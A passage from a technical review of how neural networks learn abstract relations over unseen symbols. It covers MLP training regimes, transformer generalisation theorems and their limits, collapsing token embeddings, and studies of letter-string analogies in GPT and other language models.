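|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not applicable | 50% | 75% |
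| 3 | 0.90 | 82% | 91% |
| 5 | 1.64 | 95% | 97% |
| 10 | 3.48 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With two symbols, the negative output weights do not grow larger than the positive ones, so *ρ* is about 1 and the network does no better than chance on "different" pairs.

The measured accuracies matched the formula closely, but the formula relies partly on measurement. The number 13 comes from setting *ρ* to 1.5. The theoretical estimate was about 2, and Tong and Pehlevan chose 1.5 after measuring about 1.56 in trained networks. With *ρ* set to 2, the formula would predict 96% accuracy for three symbols.

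The network also trained for a long time even when there were few symbols. Three symbols make only nine ordered pairs, but the network went through them repeatedly, well past the point where it had learnt them. Each reported score is the best test accuracy from a run, which makes the results slightly too favourable.

The formula does not contain *d*, the length of each symbol's list, and in simulations the rich network did equally well at every length. For a lazy network, by contrast, Tong and Pehlevan prove that the test error is at most of the order of

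exp(−*L*/*d*²)

To keep this bound constant, *L* has to grow as *d*², so doubling the length of the lists would require four times as many symbols. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so a lazy network might need fewer. In simulations, though, the number of symbols that lazy networks needed did grow roughly as *d*², and it was often in the hundreds or thousands.

A lazy network can learn the task because "same" and "different" pairs have different statistics. For example, the sum of all the numbers in a pair has twice the variance when the two lists are identical. But this signal gets harder to use as the lists get longer. Long random lists barely overlap, so for a lazy network they become increasingly similar to one-hot codes, and an MLP cannot generalise when its inputs are one-hot codes.

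Richness probably also explains much of the gap between the 2,000 symbols in the 2024 experiment and the five in the 2025 experiment. The earlier MLP used standard settings not chosen for richness. But it also had more layers and a different training algorithm, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

Two further results favour rich training. Tong and Pehlevan added noise so that two copies of a symbol were no longer identical. Rich networks trained on enough symbols came close to the best possible accuracy on unseen symbols, while lazier ones levelled off below it. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports that, among networks that learnt XOR (answering "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds), only the rich ones generalised to a region of inputs left out of training.

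### From number lists to images

Tong and Pehlevan then gave the same kind of MLP three same-different tasks with images, which it received as one long list of pixel values. The tests used patterns, shapes or categories that had not appeared in training.

The first was PSVRT, the task with squares of random pixels on which Kim and colleagues' convolutional networks had often failed. Rich MLPs needed far fewer training patterns than lazy ones to generalise to new patterns. Their accuracy also stayed perfect as the images grew larger, while that of lazy MLPs fell. This version was easier than the original because the squares could only occupy the cells of a grid. On a five-by-five grid, two squares can have 40 relative positions, compared with about 1,400 for freely placed squares in a 30 × 30 image. The result is still striking because MLPs have no built-in knowledge of how pixels are arranged.

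The second task used pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares. Two shapes counted as the same even if one was rotated, so the network could not just look for identical pixels. The researchers kept some of the 18 shapes for the test. Rich MLPs again needed fewer training shapes, though their accuracy fell somewhat in larger images. The 2016 study that introduced the task found that an MLP stayed at chance, and concluded that the network needed to learn simpler steps first. Tong and Pehlevan found that rich training made this unnecessary.

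The exception was CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The task was to judge whether two photographs belonged to the same category, so two different pictures of a bicycle counted as the same. The MLP received features extracted from the photographs by VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Richer MLPs generally did better on new categories, but the richest (*γ* = 1) did worst, and a slightly less rich setting worked best.

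Tong and Pehlevan suggest that the richest network overfitted, learning details of the training photographs. In this task, unlike the others, two different photographs of bicycles count as "same", so the network has to learn which differences to ignore. A hidden layer that adapts strongly to the training categories may learn to ignore the wrong ones. Richness made little difference when the features came from the earliest or latest layers of VGG-19.

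## Transformers and symbols absent from training

An MLP that receives one-hot codes directly cannot apply a relation to unseen symbols, however much data it trains on. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this as long as its answer is a label. They found that transformers can also fail when the answer is itself an unseen symbol.

A one-example test can ask for either kind of answer. After "p q q r s", a network could give a label, such as +1 for "repeat the last letter" and −1 for "repeat the last letter but one". As a template task, this is

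αββμν → +1

αβαμν → −1

In the usual test, the network must produce the letter itself, which is ν after an ABB example and μ after an ABA one. This requires it to output the right filler as well as recognise the relation, whereas giving the label only requires recognising the relation.

### A guarantee for labels

The theorem concerns a one-layer transformer, which has one round of attention followed by an MLP. Training adjusts only the last layer, which turns the network's features into a number, and all the other weights keep their random starting values. In the limit of infinite width, the network's error on any string that matches one of the templates is at most

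*C*√(log(1/*δ*) / *n*) + *C*√(1/*ρ*)

with a probability of about 1 − *δ*. The string may consist entirely of unseen symbols.

Here *n* is the number of training strings, and *ρ*, which measures how varied their fillers are, is 1 divided by the probability that the most common filler occurs in a string. If ABA and ABB strings draw their fillers evenly from 100 tokens, each token occurs in 2% of strings, so *ρ* is 50. *C* depends on the templates, their labels and the network's settings.

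Even a million strings would not reduce the term with *ρ* if they were all built from the same three tokens. Halving the whole bound requires four times as many strings and four times as many tokens. The theorem does not give a value for *C*, so it does not specify how many strings are needed.

The templates can be any finite set, as long as no string matches more than one of them. ABA and ABB qualify because A and B always stand for different symbols.

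### Why attention makes this possible

Let *X* be the matrix whose rows are the one-hot codes of a string's tokens, in order. The entry of *XX*ᵀ in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if positions *i* and *j* hold the same token, and 0 otherwise. For "p q p" the rows of *XX*ᵀ are 101, 010 and 101, and for "p q q" they are 100, 011 and 011. The string "t u t" gives the same result as "p q p", because *XX*ᵀ depends only on which positions match.

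Attention has access to this table even before training. In the theorem's network, each attention head has random weights and gives every position a random score. The scores of two positions have a correlation of 1/(1 + *γ*²) if the positions hold the same token and 0 if they do not, where *γ* is the strength of the position codes. The first and third positions therefore tend to receive similar amounts of attention in both "p q p" and "t u t". A single random head gives little information about which positions match, but the pattern across many heads depends on it.

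The last layer labels a new string by comparing its features with those of the training strings. Suppose that two "same" pairs, such as AA and BB, have a similarity of 0.6, and that any other two pairs have a similarity of 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) The unseen pair CC is then slightly more similar to the "same" training pairs than CD is. The last layer can magnify this difference by giving the "same" training pairs a total weight of 20 and the "different" ones −22:

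CC: 20 × 0.6 − 22 × 0.5 = +1

CD: 20 × 0.5 − 22 × 0.5 = −1

For an MLP with one-hot inputs, all these similarities are equal, so no choice of weights can separate CC from CD. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, with almost any settings, a transformer's similarities allow such a solution for any set of templates that meets their condition.

The same calculation suggests why transformers may need a lot of data. If the similarity between "same" pairs were 0.51, the weights would have to be 200 and −202. Any accidental similarity, such as a token shared by two training strings, would then have ten times the effect.

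Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore made the matches easier to use. A standard attention head compares positions through a table of learned weights, *W*_K *W*_Qᵀ, which they replaced with

*W*_K *W*_Qᵀ + *aI*

where *I* is the identity matrix and *a* is one extra trainable number per head. The new term adds *a* times *XX*ᵀ to the head's attention scores. On several template tasks, this cut the amount of training data needed by about a factor of ten.

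### What the theorem leaves out

The proof covers only one-layer networks with squared-error loss and a cosine function in the MLP, although Boix-Adserà and colleagues expect most other functions to work. It also doesn't cover new rules, since the test strings must follow templates from training.

The theorem's biggest simplification is that only the last layer learns. In experiments with ordinary two-layer transformers, training all the weights worked better. These networks learnt to distinguish ABA from ABB using sets of, for example, 512 or 1,024 strings, with up to 1,000 passes through each set. Training only the last layer also led to generalisation, as the theorem predicts, but it took more strings and more passes. Even with full training, a poorly chosen learning rate could prevent generalisation in a network that fitted its training strings almost perfectly.

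Musat and colleagues offer a theory in which the attention weights are also trained, for tasks that stay the same when tokens exchange names. They proved that if a network's attention weights start as a mixture of a few simple operations, gradient descent on the average error keeps them in that form. One operation matches a token with itself, as the *aI* term does. Others match a token with its usual partner, or a position with an earlier one. For a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, 28 numbers describe the whole mixture. The proof assumes that the embeddings are all at right angles to one another and that some of the weights are fixed. So far, only experiments show that a network with ordinary random weights moves towards such a mixture.

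### When names still matter

Guan and Bradic worked out how much accidental overlap between strings a classifier can tolerate when training adjusts only its last layer. They used logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, and split the score of a string into two parts:

actual score = ideal score + effect of overlaps

The ideal score is the score the string would receive if its similarity to each training string depended only on their templates. If this score is on the correct side of zero by more than the overlaps can shift it, the network labels unseen symbols correctly.

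Under this theory, if a test string contains only unseen symbols, renaming them to other unseen symbols cannot change its label, because its similarity to every training string stays the same. A network of this kind therefore gets all the fully unseen strings of a given template right or all of them wrong. Renaming can change the label if the new name is a token from training, because the string then resembles some training strings more than others. Renaming tokens within the training set can also change the label, since it may create different overlaps between strings and so a different classifier.

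Overlaps are sometimes harmless. Guan and Bradic give an example with four ABA strings and four ABB strings, each using the filler pairs (a, b), (a, c), (d, b) and (d, c). In a simplified model, an ABA string and an ABB string that share only their A filler shift the score one way, and two that share only their B filler shift it the other way. Half of the 16 ABA-ABB pairings cause a shift, but the shifts cancel out for every string. Fixed words are a more persistent problem. If every training string contains "if" or "print", the similarity these words create remains however many fillers there are.

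Varied fillers do not prevent every shortcut either. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) studies sequences in which a trigger token occurs twice and the answer is the token that followed it the first time. If the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the first answer and the second trigger, a network can find the answer by position alone. For example, when both gaps contain four tokens, the second trigger is always in position 11 and the answer in position 6. This shortcut gives perfect training accuracy and would work with unseen fillers, but it fails when the two gaps differ in length.

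Guan and Bradic also ask when an abstraction prompt helps. This is extra text that restates a problem in general terms, such as "the first item equals the third", before the network answers. They proved that a weak prompt of this kind improves the guaranteed margin only if

gain in ideal margin > growth in the bound on overlap effects

A prompt that helps to separate ABA from ABB can satisfy this condition. A prompt that only gives the string's length, three letters, adds more shared tokens without helping to separate the two patterns. The theorem applies to networks whose features are fixed and random, so it is at most a rough guide to prompting a trained language model.

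Names also affect how trained language models perform. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) tested models on problems about family relationships, written either in ordinary English or with invented words defined in the prompt, such as "wug" for "sibling". The facts and correct answers were identical, but accuracy depended on the wording. Letting the models reason at length first often narrowed the gap. The invented words stood for relations instead of fillers, so this renaming differs from the kind in Guan and Bradic's theory.

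### Copying a symbol that was never an answer

Copying is the simplest task whose answer is a symbol. A network trains on A → A, B → B and C → C, and must then answer D when it receives D. The task doesn't require recognising a relation, yet Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that transformers with longer embeddings did worse at it.

They explained the failure with an attention-only network that uses the same table of vectors for input and output. When the input is a single token, attention can only attend to that token, so the network has to learn to pass the token's vector through unchanged. Each training token teaches it to do so only in the direction of that token's vector. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so hardly any of this learning carries over to D.

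If the vectors have length 1 and *d* dimensions, the squared dot product of two of them averages 1/*d*. Early in training on *n* tokens, the network has therefore learnt roughly *n*/*d* as much about passing D through as it has about passing a training token through. With 100 training tokens, that is 10% for 1,000 dimensions and 1% for 10,000. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, as the number of dimensions goes to infinity, the error on D does not fall at all at the start of training. The proof does not cover later training or longer inputs, but their experiments with full transformers showed the same trend.

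Their remedy is again one trainable number per head. The weights that determine what a head passes on, *W*_V *W*_Oᵀ, become

*W*_V *W*_Oᵀ + *bI*

The new term passes on a copy of the vector of the token the head attends to. The same number *b* applies to every token, so a network that learns *b* from A, B and C can also copy D. With this change, the error on D falls from the start.

Adding both *aI* and *bI* also reduced the data needed for a labelling task by at least a factor of ten. In that task, the label depends on whether a string's first token fills most of the other positions. The two terms also helped a little with ordinary text. They add 288 parameters to GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, and lowered its perplexity from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small set of Wikipedia articles and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one.

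Guan and Bradic tested the two terms separately in one-layer transformers, fixing *a* and *b* each at 0 or 100. The *aI* term accounted for most of the effect when the network had to label strings as ABA or ABB. The *bI* term mattered more when the network had to output the most common token in a three-token string, especially with little training data. This is good evidence that recognising a relation and outputting a filler depend on different parts of a transformer.

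### Output vectors that collapse together

A network that can copy one unseen symbol may still confuse several unseen symbols with one another. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. Facts: A. Query: B?" The networks wrote out their reasoning before answering yes or no. Training lasted 50,000 steps of 256 new problems each, with between 150 and 9,600 different symbols. The tests used symbols drawn from 100 tokens absent from training.

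The standard transformer failed even when only the query was unseen, because it had learnt not to emit tokens that were never correct in training. Given the rule "if enchanting then" followed by an unseen token, it wrote "if enchanting then perfect" in its reasoning, never reached the query and answered "no". The network had to write a symbol down to reason with it, so here failing to emit the symbol also made the yes-or-no answer wrong.

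Lazić and colleagues then added copying heads, a variant of the *bI* repair. These heads let the network copy a single unseen symbol if training had included enough different symbols. The network still failed when every symbol in the problem was unseen, at least partly because the output vectors of the unseen tokens had become almost identical.

They proved that this happens under ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. If *W*ᵢ and *W*ⱼ are the output vectors of two unseen tokens, each step multiplies the distance between them by at most

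1 − *λη* + *ηr*²*p*

Here *λ* is the strength of the decay, *η* is the learning rate, *r* is the maximum size of the network's final features and *p* is the highest probability that the network assigns to either token on a training item. As the network learns that neither token is ever the answer, *p* approaches zero and the vectors move closer together.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. At the settings of the main experiments, it would reduce the distance by at most about 0.5% over the run. The vectors also came to point in nearly the same direction without any decay, as long as the network normalised its final features. A more likely cause is that each training item pushes the vectors of all the unseen tokens in much the same direction, away from the current features. Their shared component then grows, even if the differences between them stay the same size.

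Two ways of preventing the collapse are to freeze the vectors at their random starting values and to keep resetting them to new random ones:

| Vectors for tokens | Standard transformer | With copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails with one unseen symbol | Copes with one unseen symbol after training on 9,600 symbols, but not when all are unseen |
| Frozen | Generalises | Generalises, with higher accuracy or fewer training symbols |
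| Reset every 100 steps | Generalises with enough training symbols | Generalises |
| Reset every 100 steps, but only for the first 10,000 | Fails once the resets stop | Generalises, except with 150 training symbols |

Data diversity mattered even in the cases that eventually failed. With normally trained vectors and copying heads, networks trained on 600 or 2,400 symbols could copy a single unseen symbol early in training but later lost the ability. Only those trained on 9,600 symbols kept it.

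The collapse also occurs in large language models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the version with 1 billion weights, these tokens' vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 would mean they point in the same direction), compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the version with 27 billion weights, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 500 steps to reach 90% accuracy with letters or adjectives as symbols, and about 5,000 with the reserved tokens.

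Most new words don't cause this problem, because a language model splits them into familiar tokens. In a small additional experiment, networks performed well on new combinations of familiar tokens, but did worse when a symbol was even one token longer than those in training, often truncating it.

### Losing the ability during training

Resetting the vectors may help for a second reason. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, tested versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, saved at different stages of training. They used sentences of the form "the … is …", with a new random vector in each gap, and trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's seventh layer whether a word was a noun or an adjective, which word order alone determines in these sentences. Accuracy on the random vectors rose early in training, then fell to chance by the end.

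This result arose because the network had come to rely on what it had stored about individual words. Collapse cannot explain it, because the vectors were new and random and the network did not have to output them. Chan and colleagues found the same competition between in-context and in-weight learning with images. Regular resets make the stored knowledge useless, so the network has to keep using the sentence.

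Anand and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language and found that resets early in training were enough for the networks to handle unseen words almost perfectly from context, while still using stored knowledge for common ones. Lazić and colleagues' standard transformer lost this ability once the resets stopped, perhaps because it had to distinguish up to 20 symbols instead of two.

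Both remedies have a cost for general-purpose models. In Lazić and colleagues' tests on ordinary web text, freezing the vectors made prediction considerably worse.

Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, avoid the problem by designing a transformer whose answers cannot depend on names. The designer specifies which tokens are interchangeable, and the network makes one copy of the input for each such token. In that copy, the token appears as "this one" and all other interchangeable tokens appear as "another one". For "p q q r s", the copy for q is

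another, this, this, another, another

The same weights process each symbol's copy, and the copies exchange information through attention. The copy for a symbol s produces the score for answering s. An unseen symbol adds another copy, so the network can read and emit it. Işık and Li proved that renaming the symbols in the input renames those in the answer and changes nothing else. Their network did better than GPT-5.2 on a temporal logic task. The generalisation comes from the design, as it does with the relational bottleneck. The number of copies grows with the number of symbols.

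### What a wrong answer reveals

A network can fail to recognise a relation or fail to emit the answer, and its mistakes in a one-example test help show which. Suppose all four letters in "p q q r s" are unseen. A network that recognises ABB but cannot emit unseen symbols will answer with a familiar letter and score 0%. Most of Weyde and Kopparti's networks did this when they had comparison units but no built-in route back to the letter. A network that copies a letter from the query without recognising the relation will score 50%.

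Collapsed output vectors can also produce an accuracy of 50%. A transformer scores each possible answer by the dot product of the model's final features and the answer's output vector. If the vectors for r and s are almost identical, their scores are too, even when the features favour s. Restricting the choice to r and s excludes the familiar letters but does not remove this near-tie.

When the test asks for a label instead of a letter, the network does not have to output an unseen symbol. The test isolates recognition only if the unseen symbols have distinct input vectors. Many transformers use the same table of vectors for input and output, so if the output vectors for p, q, r and s become nearly identical, the input vectors do too, and the network cannot distinguish which symbols match.

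## Letter-string analogies in large language models

A letter-string analogy shows one change, such as "a b c d" to "a b c e", and asks for the same change to another string, such as "i j k l". Most people answer "i j k m". This is a one-example test, in which the change is the example and "i j k l" is the query. These analogies have been central to a dispute about whether large language models can reason about relations. Boix-Adserà and colleagues generated the training strings for their transformers, so they knew which symbols were new. But a large language model trains on so much text that it is hard to tell whether a given problem is new to it.

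Unlike ABA and ABB, the rule here is not an identity rule, because getting from l to m requires the order of the alphabet.

As with "p q q", one example does not fix the rule. At least four rules turn "a b c d" into "a b c e":

| Answer for "i j k l" | Rule |
|---|---|
| i j k m | Replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet |
| i j k e | Replace the last letter with e |
| i j k l | Replace every d with e |
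| a b c e | Write "a b c e", whatever the string |

Researchers call the second answer literal. They count only "i j k m" as correct, because most people prefer it. A second example, such as "p q r s" to "p q r t", would rule out the other three answers.

People agree less when the query has a different structure from the example. If "a b c" becomes "a b d", then "k j i" could become "k j j" (replacing the last letter with the next in the alphabet), "k j h" (continuing the string's backward order) or "l j i" (changing the letter furthest along in the alphabet). Burns and Holyoak (1994) used such problems to defend ACME, a hand-built analogy program, against criticisms by Melanie Mitchell, who had worked on the rival program Copycat. ACME found the most common human answers and some that Copycat could not produce. Thirty years later, Keith Holyoak and Mitchell were on opposite sides of the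 dispute about language models.

### GPT-3 against students

The dispute began with Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a set of letter-string problems with six kinds of change:

- add the next letter
- replace the last letter with the one after it
- replace the first letter with the one before it
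- remove a repeated letter
- correct a letter that is out of place
- sort the letters.

In harder problems, the query also differed from the example. It might use numbers instead of letters, double each letter, or reverse the order of the letters. GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of text, and this version was further trained on human feedback, but the researchers gave it no practice on these tasks. They therefore call the test zero-shot, although each problem contains one example.

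GPT-3 did better than the average student, with 1.76 times the odds of a correct answer, mostly because of the simplest problems. Much the same kinds of problem were difficult for both, with a correlation of 0.70 between GPT-3's accuracy and the students'. Some problems went beyond letters, such as how to change "cold cool warm" if "a b c" becomes "a b d". GPT-3 did well on these too, though less evenly.

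The same paper introduced digit matrices, a text version of Raven's puzzles. Each is a three-by-three grid of numbers with the last cell missing, so the solver sees two complete rows instead of one example. GPT-3 again beat the average of 40 students, though the best student got every problem right. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without being trained to do so.

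### Changing the alphabet

The ordinary alphabet appears throughout a language model's training data, and letter-string problems have been in print since the 1980s, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general way to check for this, using "counterfactual tasks" that keep the reasoning the same but change an assumption that usually holds. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on the altered task as on the usual one.

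Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, applied the idea to letter strings, using larger steps between letters and a shuffled alphabet. People still did well, but GPT-3's accuracy fell sharply on every kind of change except removing a repeated letter, which can be spotted without using an alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, and made seven alphabets of each type. For example, if b and u trade places, the alphabet begins "a u c d e", and the successor of a is u. Each type had 420 problems, as did the ordinary alphabet. Another 40 problems used invented alphabets of ten non-letter symbols. People and models were both given the altered alphabet.

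The simplest problems went to 136 people, two of whom failed attention checks, and to three GPT models. A longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), added problems whose queries differed from the example in one to three ways, for a total of 263 participants. Accuracy over all the alphabets was:

| Differences between example and query | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
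|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

The symbol alphabets count only towards the first two rows, and GPT-3's figure in the second row leaves them out.

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models got worse as more letters moved and did even worse with symbols. The harder problems are much weaker evidence of a difference between people and models, because both scored low even with the ordinary alphabet. People's accuracy also dropped substantially when a problem combined symbols with one other difference.

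GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes continued a string using the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, a mistake people rarely made. One cause may be that the alphabet stored in the models' weights overrides the one in the prompt, which looks like the competition between in-weight and in-context learning that Chan and colleagues studied. This can't be the full explanation, because the models did worst on invented symbol alphabets, which had no stored order to interfere.

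Some answers marked wrong still followed a valid rule. In a sample of errors on the simplest problems, 39% of people's errors followed an alternative rule, such as the literal one, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. If the sample is typical, accuracy understates how often answers followed a valid rule by roughly 10 percentage points for people, 12 for GPT-4 and 3 for GPT-3.

### Did the models fail at counting?

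Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To compare two letters, a model has to find their positions in a list, and language models were known to count badly. So they gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. They used Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet, which begins "x y l k w b f z t" and has "q a h v g m" as its 13th to 18th letters.

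In one problem, "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", and the query is "k w b f". GPT-4's solution amounts to three steps:

1. The letters q, a, h and v are in positions 13 to 16, and m is in position 18, so the last letter has moved forward two places.
2. The letters k, w, b and f are in positions 4 to 7, so the last letter should move to position 9.
3. The letter in position 9 is t, so the answer is "k w b t".

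In the published version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 alone scored 21.7%, while GPT-4 with code did about as well as a comparison group of 196 people, who solved six problems each. The researchers did not tell GPT-4 to use code or that positions mattered. When they told the version with code not to run any, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. GPT-4 also improved when it wrote out its reasoning without code, but it still scored well below people.

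They also checked whether GPT-4 had already seen the problems, since Hodel and West's were public. It did equally well on a new shuffled alphabet. One type of problem showed how much depended on counting. When the example added a letter two places further on, GPT-4 with code got nine out of ten wrong because it assumed a step of one without running code to check.

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation, arguing that a solver needs to know only which letter comes next, not that b is the sixth letter of an altered alphabet. GPT-4 named the next letter in altered alphabets almost perfectly, and it named the previous letter correctly 97% of the time in alphabets where letters had moved. Lewis and Mitchell also pointed out that code had helped less with sorting and with correcting a letter. The designers of letter-string problems had deliberately excluded arithmetic, so a solution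 that calculates with positions misses the purpose of the test.

Both sides' measurements may be right. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters of the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time. It could apparently find the next letter when asked, but could not reliably recognise that one given letter came right after another. An analogy requires both abilities, because the solver has to infer the step from the example and then apply it to the query.

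In the experiment with code, GPT-4 could work out which comparison a problem called for and write a program to make it, so its low score without code did not show that it was unable to represent the rule. But the program also turned an unfamiliar order into ordinary numbers, which GPT-4 knew well, so the experiment left open whether the model could reason about a new order without that translation. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones. That is a fair defence of the system as a whole, but we learn less from it about the network inside.

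Counting also fails to explain one of Lewis and Mitchell's results on the digit matrices. They moved the missing cell from the bottom right to a random place, or replaced the digits with symbols:

| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Missing cell moved | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Symbols in place of digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 could locate the missing cell in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it had not misread the format. A more likely reason is that language models learn to continue text, and the answer is a continuation only when the last cell is missing.

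The symbols made almost no difference. Lewis and Mitchell left out problems in which numbers rise or fall, because symbols have no natural order. The remaining rules depended on which cells contained the same items. This suggests that the models' difficulty with symbol alphabets came from the new order, not the symbols themselves.

### Children, adults and four later models

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The study gave 15 short problems to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models from 2024. Five problems used the Latin alphabet, five used the Greek alphabet and five used an invented list of keyboard symbols. Each model took about 55 versions of the test.

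| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models did better than the children in the Latin alphabet, and all four did worse than them with symbols.

Stevenson and colleagues then tested each rule separately. All the models could repeat a letter or symbol in any of the alphabets, which only requires copying. With symbols, they had trouble moving back one place or moving two places in either direction, though some did better at moving forward one place. Models trained to predict the next token have had far more practice at continuing lists than at reading them backwards.

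When asked directly for the neighbours of a letter or symbol, Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%, so poor knowledge of the order doesn't fully explain the drop. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that a model needs an alphabet stored in its weights to use it flexibly in an analogy. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) had similarly found that a smaller Llama model became less accurate the further an alphabet departed from the usual one.

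The test was also harder for the models in one respect, because Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, which left no room to work through a problem in writing. However, the models received a worked example in the instructions and could refer back to their earlier answers.

### From meanings to symbols

Letter strings have very little meaning, so analogies between them are easy to control but unlike most analogies that people use. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, tested analogies that link the meanings of words to strings of symbols. In an invented example, "ant" is paired with six stars and "dog" with four, so "bird" should be paired with two. Solving it requires recognising that the number of stars matches the number of legs, and knowing how many legs a bird has.

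The best models matched people in several conditions, but responded differently from people when the researchers varied the task or added misleading words. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Claude 3 reached the human level on the problems that required knowing what words mean, while two other models fell short. Musker and colleagues conclude that language models can show one way analogy might work, but are unlikely to show how it works in people.

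### Models of 2025 and 2026

There appear to be no published scores on altered alphabets for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write out many steps before they answer. Stevenson and colleagues' study came out in April 2026, but the models it tested are two years older. The low scores with symbols are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

Results on related tasks suggest that the newer models would do much better, at least if counting was the main obstacle. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on counting letters, with 3,000 answers in each condition. Accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. Many current models can also run code, which was enough to bring GPT-4 to human level.

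Small models still do poorly on some letter-string problems, even in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small open models on changes such as "a b c" to "a b d" and "b c d" to "a c d", with 500 problems for each rule and number of examples. With two examples, both models largely solved the first kind. On the second, a Gemma model copied the unchanged last letter correctly every time, but it replaced the first letter with the previous letter of the alphabet only 23.6% of the time.

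ARC-AGI is a better-known series of abstraction tests. Its first two versions usually give several examples of each rule. According to *ARCANA* (2026), large language models have become the dominant approach to these two versions, while the third requires a model to explore an unfamiliar environment and infer the goal.

### Why the scores say little about architecture

A high score on letter strings could come from a general ability to compare relations, from similar problems in the training data, or from both. New problems make the second explanation less likely but cannot rule it out, because the model may have trained on others with the same structure. Webb and colleagues' digit matrices, for instance, were new in 2022 but were modelled on Raven's much older puzzles. In experiments with small networks, researchers can count how often each token filled each role in training, but they cannot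 do this for GPT-4 without access to its training data.

Researchers could not isolate the effect of the architecture even with a complete record of the training data. Gemma-2 27B and Llama-3.1 405B are both transformers, yet they scored 39% and 74% on the Greek problems. They differ in size and training data, among other things, and any of these differences could explain the gap. To credit attention with a language model's success, researchers would need to train a network without attention on the same text and give it the same test.

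Failures are as hard to interpret as successes. GPT-4 scored 21.7% without running code and reached the human level when it could run code. Its architecture was the same in both cases, so the lower score cannot have reflected a limit on what transformers can represent.

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) uses the digit matrices to argue that, when comparing models with people, researchers need to specify how a particular reasoning process would show up in the model before they count a correct answer as evidence of it. One option is to check whether the model's internal representations encode the relation, as researchers have done with Llama 3 on the simpler ABA and ABB patterns.

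## How a pretrained language model completes ABA and ABB

Some language models have public weights, so researchers can record and change a model's activity while it runs. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this for ABA and ABB patterns in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, mainly using Llama-3.1 70B, a transformer from Meta with 70 billion weights.

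A typical prompt gives the examples "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", then the query "ks ixe", for which the right answer is "ks". Llama answered 95% of 2,000 such two-example prompts correctly, although it could choose any token in its vocabulary. The paper gives Llama's one-example accuracy only as a point on a graph, so the best one-example figures come from later research on smaller models.

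The fillers were random English tokens, many of them word fragments. Llama had already seen them in pretraining, because they came from its own vocabulary and models of this kind train on trillions of tokens of text. It had no further training for the task.

### One prompt in three stages

Suppose the examples are "p q p" and "t u t" and the query is "r s". In the real prompts, a separator follows each query token, and the model predicts the answer at the separator after s.

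Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which have their own query, key and value vectors and work side by side. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in all. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head complete the pattern:

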